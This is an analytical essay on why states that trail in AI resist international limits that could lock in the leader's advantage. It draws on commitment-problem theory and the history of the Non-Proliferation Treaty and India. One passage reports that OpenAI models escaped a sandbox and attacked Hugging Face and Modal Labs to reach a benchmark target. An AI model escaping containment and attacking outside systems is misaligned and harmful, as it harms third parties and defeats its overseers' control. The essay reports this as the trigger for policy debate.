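# Why states that trail in AI object to limits that would freeze the gap

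## Leading states, trailing states and kinds of limit

International limits on artificial intelligence are rules under which several states would hold back the development of the most capable AI systems, for instance by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train one. Such limits have been proposed, but no agreement is in force. States that are behind in AI raise the entrenchment objection, which is that if everyone holds back while one state is ahead, that state may stay ahead for good. Governments without nuclear weapons raised the same objection in the 1960s against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

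The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable AI systems and the most computing power ("compute"). Every other state is a trailing state, whether it is a few months behind or has no significant AI developer. The gap is the leading state's advantage over trailing states.

### Who leads and who trails

The United States is the leading state in late 2026. The leading models in November came from American companies. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, covers Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 from OpenAI, Gemini Neon from Google and Fable 5.2 from Anthropic. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Nvidia, also an American company, designs roughly 90% of the specialised processors that AI developers use worldwide.

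China is the only trailing state that is a close rival, meaning that its developers train models near the frontier and it can plausibly expect to catch up. Many of its companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

A middle power has some of what advanced AI requires (laboratories, money, chip factories, large data centres) but no developer that competes with the best American and Chinese ones. Most of the nine countries that joined the United States in a November declaration on AI supply chains fit this description. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists them as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A country can still be a middle power if it hosts a leading laboratory that a foreign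 company owns. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

Most states have no frontier AI developer. Laos and Pakistan are examples, and both were among the 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Such countries take part in AI mainly by using models built by others.

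### Three measures of a gap

One can measure the gap by how many months ago the leader had what the trailing state has now, by each side's current scores on the same tests, or by each side's compute, meaning its stock of chips. These measures can give different results, and for China they differ a good deal.

China's best AI model scores almost as well as the best American one. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The gap is more noticeable when measured in time. A US Commerce Department analysis, reported in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months. China seems further behind in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called its chip industry "probably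 many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent has an interest in saying so, because his government's export policy aims to keep that industry behind, but ChinaTalk also describes China as short of chips.

A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, partly because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk points out. Very large differences in hardware therefore produce only modest differences in test scores. For example, if each step took ten times as much compute, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by one step, and a state with a hundredth would trail by two.

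Following is also easier than leading. A developer a few months behind can use methods that others have already shown to work, and it can train its models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. ChinaTalk calls this effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, and estimates that China would be about twice as far behind without it.

A change in the leader's speed can also change a rival's lag in months while the gap in scores stays the same. The lag is roughly the gap in capability divided by the leader's rate of progress over that stretch. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well the company's models predict text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining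 loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. A rival 0.022 behind OpenAI was a year behind at the old pace and would be about seven weeks behind at the new one, with no gain in capability.

A state with more chips can also run more copies of its models and try more experiments. Two states whose best models score nearly the same on a test can therefore still differ greatly in what they can do with AI.

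### Why limits are under discussion now

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and over four days attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a second firm, Modal Labs. Their target was a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking Washington to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The US government has refused to slow down, and the companies' staff and leaders have argued with the White House since then.

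The letter's signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they add that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development. This request is narrower than much of the commentary suggested. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* makes clear that the signatories are not asking for a pause now.

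The number of signatories soon reached 1,293, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it happens internationally. It matters to a trailing state, though, that the request comes from inside the leading state. The signatories addressed the American government, and all the employers that The Indian Express names are American except the French company Mistral.

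President Donald Trump responded in September that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributes the refusal to competition with China, writing that Trump sees leadership in AI as a geopolitical contest and minimal regulation as the way to keep that lead. Before meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

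His tone has varied. Reuters (2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, reported a softer line in early November. Yet he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.)

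Washington refuses limits on the pace of AI development but accepts a fair number of other measures. In September it agreed with Beijing on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent has since said the two sides plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 3 December, the companies that signed the US administration's voluntary AI accord set dates for hiring external auditors and adopting internal controls. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) restricts how fast capabilities may grow.

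Two newer developments could change this position. First, Democrats won the November midterm elections, and several prominent ones want to slow the building of data centres or AI development itself. The effect may be delayed. One executive in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) expects the capacity already under construction to sustain progress through 2028. Second, the companies have gone further than their staff's letter. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and called for "speed limits" in federal law, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. For now, the leading state's government also does not want the limits that trailing states object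 to.

### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling forbids everyone to go above one level. The simplest example would be a rule against training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI and its competitors is close to this. He wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. The limits would bind companies, which could move on to the next limit once they met that standard. Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit, but he expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics was at about 0.76.

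A ceiling has to be defined by some measure, and the choice of measure can favour one party. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observes that Anthropic's models break text into many more tokens (the small pieces that a model predicts one at a time) for each word. That lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic much closer to the same ceiling than OpenAI. Two companies in San Francisco would have to argue over which measure to use, so rival governments certainly would too.

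A rate limit lets everyone keep advancing, but no faster than a set speed. For example, a rule could bar any developer from more than doubling its training compute in a year. A rate limit can constrain both leading and trailing states from the first day, whereas a ceiling just above the leader's present level leaves a trailing state free to advance for a while.

A status rule gives different rights to states that had a capability by a set date and states that did not. The standard example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI equivalent might allow states that had trained a model of a certain size by the end of 2026 to continue under inspection and forbid all others to start. Two states with the same ability in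 2030 would then have different rights if only one had trained such a model by the deadline.

Input denial means withholding chips, equipment or access to models from another state. The American restrictions on selling advanced processors to China are the main example. TechRadar reports that the H200 is the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. The US Commerce Department has also added restrictions on the processors that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

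States can agree on a ceiling, a rate limit or a status rule, and a trailing state that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign or ask for something in return. With input denial, the denying state imposes the limit without the target's agreement, although the suppliers may well agree among themselves. The signatories of November's supply-chain declaration pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and when reporters asked about the declaration, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reports.

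The leading state could also put a ceiling or a rate limit on its own developers alone, which would not require any trailing state to sign an agreement. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down in this way without losing its lead.

### What each trailing state stands to lose

A close rival would mainly lose the chance to overtake the leader. China's developers are near enough to the frontier that a ceiling or a rate limit could restrict them within months, just as years of investment were bringing them level. Even a limit that China never joined would hurt its developers, because they build on American developers' work and would have fewer new models to learn from.

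A middle power would mostly lose the option of reaching the frontier later. A ceiling at the frontier would not stop anything its developers are doing this year, because they are too far below it. A status rule could remove the option permanently, and the controls used to enforce any limit, such as those on large data centres, might affect projects that a middle power has already planned. American diplomats are already arguing against such projects on other grounds. Hajdari describes a July cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to counter European talk of "AI sovereignty" and to present efforts to build rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources.

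A country with no frontier developer would lose almost nothing directly from a ceiling on frontier training, because it could not do such training for many years anyway, but it would be exposed to side effects. If the limit also restricted open-weight models, the country could lose systems it can now download for free and adapt to its needs. If chip controls came with the limit, hospitals and universities might find ordinary computing harder to buy. The country might also have no part in writing the rules. When Xi launched the Shanghai organisation, he presented it as an answer to developing countries' demand for a greater say and promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years.

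## The argument that a limit entrenches the leader

States with very different things to lose from a limit can make the same argument against it. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes a short version from Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who said in September that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". Written out, the argument has five premises:

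1. One state leads in AI and the others trail.
2. Without a limit, at least one trailing state would narrow the gap.
3. The limit would stop it from doing so.
4. The limit would last, or the leader would use its advantage in the meantime to gain something that outlasts the limit.
5. The trailing state would lose more by staying behind than it would gain from the limit, for example through a lower risk of catastrophe.

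If all five hold, the trailing state should refuse the limit or ask for something in return.

The United States leads at present, but China is plausibly catching up. Its leading models have traded places with American ones at the top of various benchmarks since early 2025, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Laos, by contrast, is not catching up, so a freeze would not deprive it of a position it was about to reach.

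The length of the limit also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year delay would hurt a rival that was gaining, but much less than permanent inferiority would. To model such a pause, Gan assumes that each country keeps the same share of strategic control as it would have in an open race. A trailing state that expects to catch up would reject that assumption, because it objects that a pause now would leave it with a smaller share than it would get in an open race.

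### Four routes to entrenchment

A frontier developer spends heavily on chips, data centres and staff before it sees results. The leader has already collected much of the return on its own spending, but a limit can stop the follower after it has spent the money and before it reaches the position it was investing to gain.

The leader can also keep earning money from its existing models while a limit on training is in force. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause on training points out that inference (running existing models for users) could continue in both countries. Everyone would then lose less from a pause, but the state with more chips and customers would gain most from continued inference, and it could spend the proceeds on more chips. The gap in capability scores could then stay the same for years while the gap in compute widened.

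The leader may also write the rules, including the choice of measure and when to loosen the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without a termination clause can end if all parties consent, and a party usually cannot withdraw on its own. An AI limit drafted that way would give the leader a veto over when its rivals could start catching up again. The rivals would also have a veto, but less reason to use it. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances. States would probably then disagree about who should control the organisation.

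Chinese commentators have raised this objection. A China Daily editorial, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, compared the coordination that American AI executives proposed in September to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert, also holds that interested parties should not set the pace.

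Finally, a limit can entrench the leader if the agreement collapses, because the leader can then break out faster. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. The follower could therefore cheat throughout a 36-month pause and overtake the frozen frontier, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A leader that already has enough data centres would also avoid construction delays. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

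Gan's numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of what the two countries can do. In the scenario, a longer pause is also riskier for the leader, because compute keeps growing and a follower that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

### A worked example

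Whether a limit preserves the gap depends on the kind of limit and on which state was growing faster before it. Suppose the leader has 100 points of capability on an arbitrary scale and gains 20 a year, while the follower has 90 and gains 25. Without a limit, the follower gains 5 points a year on the leader and catches up in two years.

Under a common rate limit of 5 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points for as long as the limit lasts, but the follower falls further behind in time. It is six months behind the leader when the limit starts and two years behind after two years. A temporary limit, however, only postpones parity. If it ran for five years and both sides then returned to their old speeds, the follower would draw level in year seven.

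A ceiling of 105 closes the gap. The leader reaches it in three months and has to stop. The follower reaches it in about seven months and catches up, well over a year sooner than it would have without a limit. A trailing state that cared only about the gap should be happy to sign, but it should check where the ceiling is. If the ceiling were 95 and the leader could keep its existing system, the limit would in practice be a status rule, because the leader would stay at 100 and the follower would have to stop at 95.

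An outright status rule that holds the follower at 95 and leaves the leader free is much worse for the follower. After a year the leader has 120 and the gap is 25. If input denial cuts the follower's annual gain from 25 to 15, the gap is 15 after a year and grows by 5 each year after that.

With the growth rates reversed, the leader gains 25 points a year and the follower 20. Without a limit, the follower falls another 5 points behind every year. The same rate limit holds the gap at 10 points, which now protects the follower. The table shows the gap after one year under both trends. In both cases, input denial takes 10 points off the follower's annual gain.

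| Limit | Gap if the follower grows faster | Gap if the leader grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 |
| Rate limit of 5 a year | 10 | 10 |
| Ceiling of 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Status rule holding the follower at 95 | 25 | 30 |
| Input denial | 15 | 25 |

The entrenchment objection holds for a rate limit only if the trailing state was catching up. It holds for status rules and input denial whichever side was growing faster. It does not hold for a ceiling slightly above the leader's present level, at least as far as capability is concerned. But if the leader's AI systems began to speed up its research before other states' systems did the same, a follower that had been closing the gap could start falling further behind, and might then want the rate limit it had rejected.

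The same arithmetic explains how American and Chinese critics can attack a slowdown for opposite reasons. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom expert, told Global Times that leaders who find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. The same article reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. In the example, Johnson is right if the limit applies only to the leader, because the follower would draw level in six months if the leader alone had to keep to 5 points a year. Ma's objection holds for a shared rate limit, provided that China is the one growing faster.

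The example assumes that the follower gains 25 points a year whatever the leader does, but real followers learn from the leader. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from this diffusion. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. A ceiling would therefore close the gap more slowly than the example suggests, and a limit on the leader alone would be less dangerous for the leader. I would not put much weight on the exact share, because Gan infers it from an assumed lag and catch-up time.

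### The commitment problem

To answer the objection, the leader could promise to lift the limit later, share its earnings or refrain from using its advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would halt the most advanced AI development for as long as safety research needs, and it suggests attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure. A trailing state has to judge whether the leader will keep such promises once it no longer needs that state's signature.

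Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle: war is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that no authority above them can enforce the deal. In Fearon's model, state A would win a war against state B with probability $p_1$ today and with a higher probability, $p_2$, from the next period on. Once A is stronger it will demand more, whatever it promised earlier, because B will then have to accept. B foresees this and attacks now if

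$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one, and $c_B$ is B's cost of fighting. Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to what a war would cost it. B need not expect A to attack. It fears the peace that it would have to accept later. Both states also know exactly what the other wants, so reassurance about intentions would not help.

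Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism is at work when striking first brings an advantage and when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more, in one period, than the states save by not fighting. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war reduces to

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and $d$ is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize and that the rising state has a 40% chance of winning today. Its rival can expect 60% of the remaining four-fifths by fighting now, which is 48% of the total. If the rising state's chance then went up to 70%, it could insist on 56%, which would leave the rival with 44%, so the rival does better to fight at once. If the chance rose only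 to 60%, the rival would keep 52% and would prefer to wait.

### What it adds to the objection

The commitment problem supports the premise that the leader's advantage would outlast the limit. A trailing state can believe that the leader is sincere and still refuse the limit, because a later government with more power will have more reason to break the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this to a United States that has gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI. It describes a power shift problem, in which the gains from using that advantage could outweigh even a substantial commitment, and a type shift problem, in which having so much power may change what the government wants, so that rivals cannot rely on its present intentions either.

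Accepting a limit is also a concession that can weaken a state in the next round of bargaining. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A trailing state that gives up frontier training could likewise have less to bargain with when the parties renegotiate the limit. It should therefore ask for compensation that the leader cannot easily take back, such as trained engineers or chips on its own territory, rather than remote access that the leader can switch off.

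Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which states never fight over such concessions as long as small ones shift power only slightly. They make a series of small deals, even though the side that concedes grows weaker with each one. War becomes possible when a concession shifts power abruptly, as when a state hands over a strategic mountain pass. By analogy, a limit with frequent reviews would require less trust than one that left only one state past a major threshold, such as the automation of AI research.

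### Where it cuts against the leader

Under the ceiling of 105 in the example, the follower catches up with the leader within months, and it too cannot credibly promise how it will use its new strength. The leader is then the declining state in Fearon's model, so it has a reason to reject the ceiling and choose input denial even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

If the leader is pulling away, however, the trailing state has a motive to act early. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a state that falls behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack the leader while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. A leader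 that takes this risk seriously has a selfish reason to slow down. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because this may avert an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

A limit that froze the balance of power would remove this motive on both sides. If $\Delta$ is zero, Powell's condition for war cannot hold as long as fighting destroys anything at all. The freeze that trailing states object to is therefore also what would make the limit stabilising. A follower that was about to overtake the leader would have to give up that prospect in return for stability, while one that was falling behind would give up nothing.

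A leader that is confident of winning may still refuse a limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the trailing state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. A trailing state that already thinks the limit favours the leader would then be making concessions to secure a limit that it expects will keep it behind.

All of this assumes that a lead in AI quickly brings a great deal of power. Another Lawfare article disputes that, arguing that AI capabilities will spread even faster than the weapons of earlier arms races did and that a temporary lead will bring minimal rewards. If so, a trailing state would lose little from a frozen gap and would have little reason to attack a leader that was pulling away.

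## The charge that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates

Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which leaves five countries with nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Many of those parties complain that its terms are unequal, and India has given that as its reason for staying out since 1968. After decades of dispute, it is possible to see which promises the leading states kept and what happened to a state that refused to sign.

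### Two classes of state

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. India first tested in 1974, and only an amendment could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

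UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out different duties for the two classes. In Article I, nuclear-weapon states agree not to give the weapons to anyone or help other states build them. This restricts them little, because they have good reasons to keep the weapons to themselves. In Article II, the other parties agree not to build or acquire any. Article III also requires these parties, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes.

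Two further articles offer something in return. Under Article IV, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commit to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all parties must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, calls these the two grand bargains without which there would have been no treaty. States without nuclear weapons would forgo them if the others eventually disarmed, and would accept inspection if it did not hold back their nuclear industries.

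Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also block changes to the treaty, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it cannot move to the other class by arguing for it within the treaty.

### Three complaints

Critics often run three complaints together, although each would need a different remedy.

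The complaint about unequal rights is that the treaty divides states into classes, so it would stand even if every party kept every promise. Weiss recounts that V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the negotiations, compared the weapon states to a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who banned drinking though he was a drunkard himself. Only a single rule for all states would resolve the complaint.

The complaint about a broken promise is that the two classes of state were tolerable only for a time, because Article VI was supposed to end them. The article has no deadline, and NTI, an American research organisation, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament. In their defence, the nuclear-weapon states can point out that Article VI obliges them to negotiate but not to eliminate their weapons by any date, and that the United States and Russia dismantled many of theirs after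 the Cold War. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but according to Weiss the next American administration repudiated them. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that Indonesia's government counted more than 12,000 warheads worldwide in 2026.

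Some states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection complain that they still cannot buy the nuclear technology they want. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article IV left such plants legal for every party, partly to satisfy West Germany, but exporting states later formed groups to restrict the trade in them. At a conference of the parties in 1995, Iran called export controls a violation of the treaty. The suppliers answered that licensing was how they met their own duty not to help others get a bomb, according to *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995). Each side could cite an article of the treaty that supported it. The complaint is stronger from a state with a clean inspection record than from Iran, which the IAEA's board has found in non-compliance.

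### India's refusal in 1968

India had pressed for a different kind of treaty. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned members of the disarmament committee in Geneva proposed principles for one, including an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations. The UN General Assembly accepted the principles that November. The United States and the Soviet Union then produced a draft that India believed ignored them. On 12 June 1968 the Assembly approved the draft by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. These details come from *NPT@50*, an archival study from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi.

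India's stated reasons included all three complaints. It objected that only states without weapons had to accept inspection, that the existing arsenals could keep growing indefinitely, and that the disarmament clause was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". It also objected to the treatment of "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers then hoped to use for civilian work such as excavation. Under Article V, the weapon states would carry out these explosions for others at low cost, but no other state could develop the devices.

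India's delegation had called an earlier version of this arrangement "atomic apartheid". The phrase began as a complaint about being denied nuclear explosives for civilian work. Weiss notes that no state has ever used Article V, and that the United States and Russia both concluded that nuclear explosions had no advantage over conventional ones for such work. A trailing state can fight hard for a technology it later finds it did not need, because nobody knows at the time which technologies will matter.

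India also had a security problem that the treaty would have made worse. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have let China keep and expand its arsenal while barring India from ever building one. The nuclear powers offered security assurances through the UN Security Council, but only to states that signed the treaty, and India did not consider them credible.

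### The vote of 1995

The treaty initially ran for only 25 years. Under Article X, a conference would then decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995, the states without nuclear weapons could therefore withhold their support for an indefinite extension.

Eleven non-aligned states proposed extending the treaty in 25-year periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. A South African legal analysis had described a stricter version, in which each new period would begin only if states voted for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. Under either version, the nuclear-weapon states would have had to show some progress on disarmament every 25 years or risk losing the treaty.

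The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Rauf and Johnson report heavy diplomatic pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Russia, but do not think it explains the result. About 80 of the 116 states that spoke in the opening debate already favoured indefinite extension, and Canada's draft resolution for it had 103 sponsors. Most states had concluded they were safer with the treaty. The non-aligned states also failed to agree on an alternative until late April, after the conference had begun.

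In return for their consent, they got a package that included a stronger review process, a test-ban treaty by 1996, negotiations to stop producing fissile material for weapons and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, according to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, judged that without these side decisions perhaps a third of the parties would not have agreed.

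The exchange was still lopsided, and it raised the commitment problem again. The extension was permanent as soon as the conference adopted it, whereas the weapon states would have to fulfill their commitments over many years, and the treaty would now stay in force even if they didn't. Kimball and Rydell write that non-aligned states had feared an indefinite extension would let the five weapon states keep their arsenals forever without having to account for them. Review conferences still meet about every five years, but the treaty continues regardless of their outcome.

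### The test ban and "nuclear apartheid"

India was the first state to call for an end to nuclear testing, in 1954, and in 1993 it co-sponsored the resolution to negotiate a ban. But in 1996 it rejected the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The ban forbids nuclear explosions by anyone, so it does not divide states into classes. India objected that it would still affect states very differently. The five nuclear-weapon states had carried out over 2,000 tests by then and would keep everything they had learned, while India had carried out one. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the ban was a ceiling set below the leaders' existing level. India wanted it to come with a timetable for disarmament, such as Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 plan for eliminating nuclear weapons by 2010.

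The conference that negotiated the ban worked by consensus, so India could block the text there. Belgium and Australia instead took it to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The negotiators had added a clause requiring 44 named states, including India, to join before the ban could enter into force, and it is still not in force.

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. Singh (1998) argues in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 made the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear states permanently legitimate. In his view, India could accept leaving its nuclear option undeclared while nuclear weapons lacked that legitimacy, but after 1995 it had to declare itself a nuclear power or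 accept a permanently lower rank. If the five believe that nuclear weapons keep them safe, Singh asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

Singh uses "apartheid" to describe both the treaty's list of five nuclear-weapon states and the protection that many states without such weapons receive from a nuclear-armed ally. In his account, such protection covered the Americas, Europe, the former Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia remained outside. Forgoing nuclear weapons under the treaty was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for Germany or Japan than for India, because an ally's arsenal already protected them.

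The comparison with apartheid is apt in one respect, because the rule assigns a permanent rank based on a past fact that no one can change, but it is misleading in others. South Africa's government classified people by race and without their consent, whereas states choose whether to join the treaty, and one of the five privileged states is Asian. South Africa itself helped to broker the permanent extension that Singh attacks, a year after apartheid ended. Singh's remedy is also odd for a critic of apartheid. He still calls for universal disarmament, but in the meantime he wants India to join the privileged states, which would leave most of the others no better off.

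### Principle and interest

India's stand in 1968 looks much less principled in its internal documents than in its speeches. IDSA reproduces three of these documents from that April. In the first, the diplomat M. A. Husain advised the delegation not to propose amendments, because that might imply that India would sign an amended treaty. He thought it was hard to defend the demand that a treaty on the spread of weapons also cover existing arsenals, but recommended that India keep making it to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". He also warned against overemphasizing the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering better security guarantees. A committee of senior officials then decided that the delegation should vote for stronger disarmament clauses but say that these did not go far enough. In the third document, a covering note to the final instructions,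 the prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, as it judged other political events.

IDSA also finds that India had decided to refuse before the superpowers submitted their joint draft in March 1968. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem, because Indian diplomats had been arguing over the main terms since 1965 and knew roughly what they were rejecting. Weiss thinks India's position became fixed once it was clear that the cut-off date would count China, but not India, as a nuclear-weapon state.

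Weiss describes how India worked towards a bomb while condemning the non-proliferation system and calling for disarmament. In 1960 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, how long a bomb would take. Bhabha said about a year, and Nehru told him not to build one until instructed. The 1974 test used plutonium made with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, which India had bought for peaceful use. India called that test a peaceful explosion until 1997, when Raja Ramanna, one of the bomb's designers, admitted that "a bomb is a bomb". In June 1995 India told the International Court of Justice that no state could lawfully manufacture nuclear weapons, although in 1981 it had made the plutonium core for at least one of the devices it would test in 1998.

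Singh presents the 1998 tests as a response to the events of 1995 and 1996, which he says left India "no option". Those events may well explain the timing of the tests, but they cannot explain why India had a bomb, because that core predates them.

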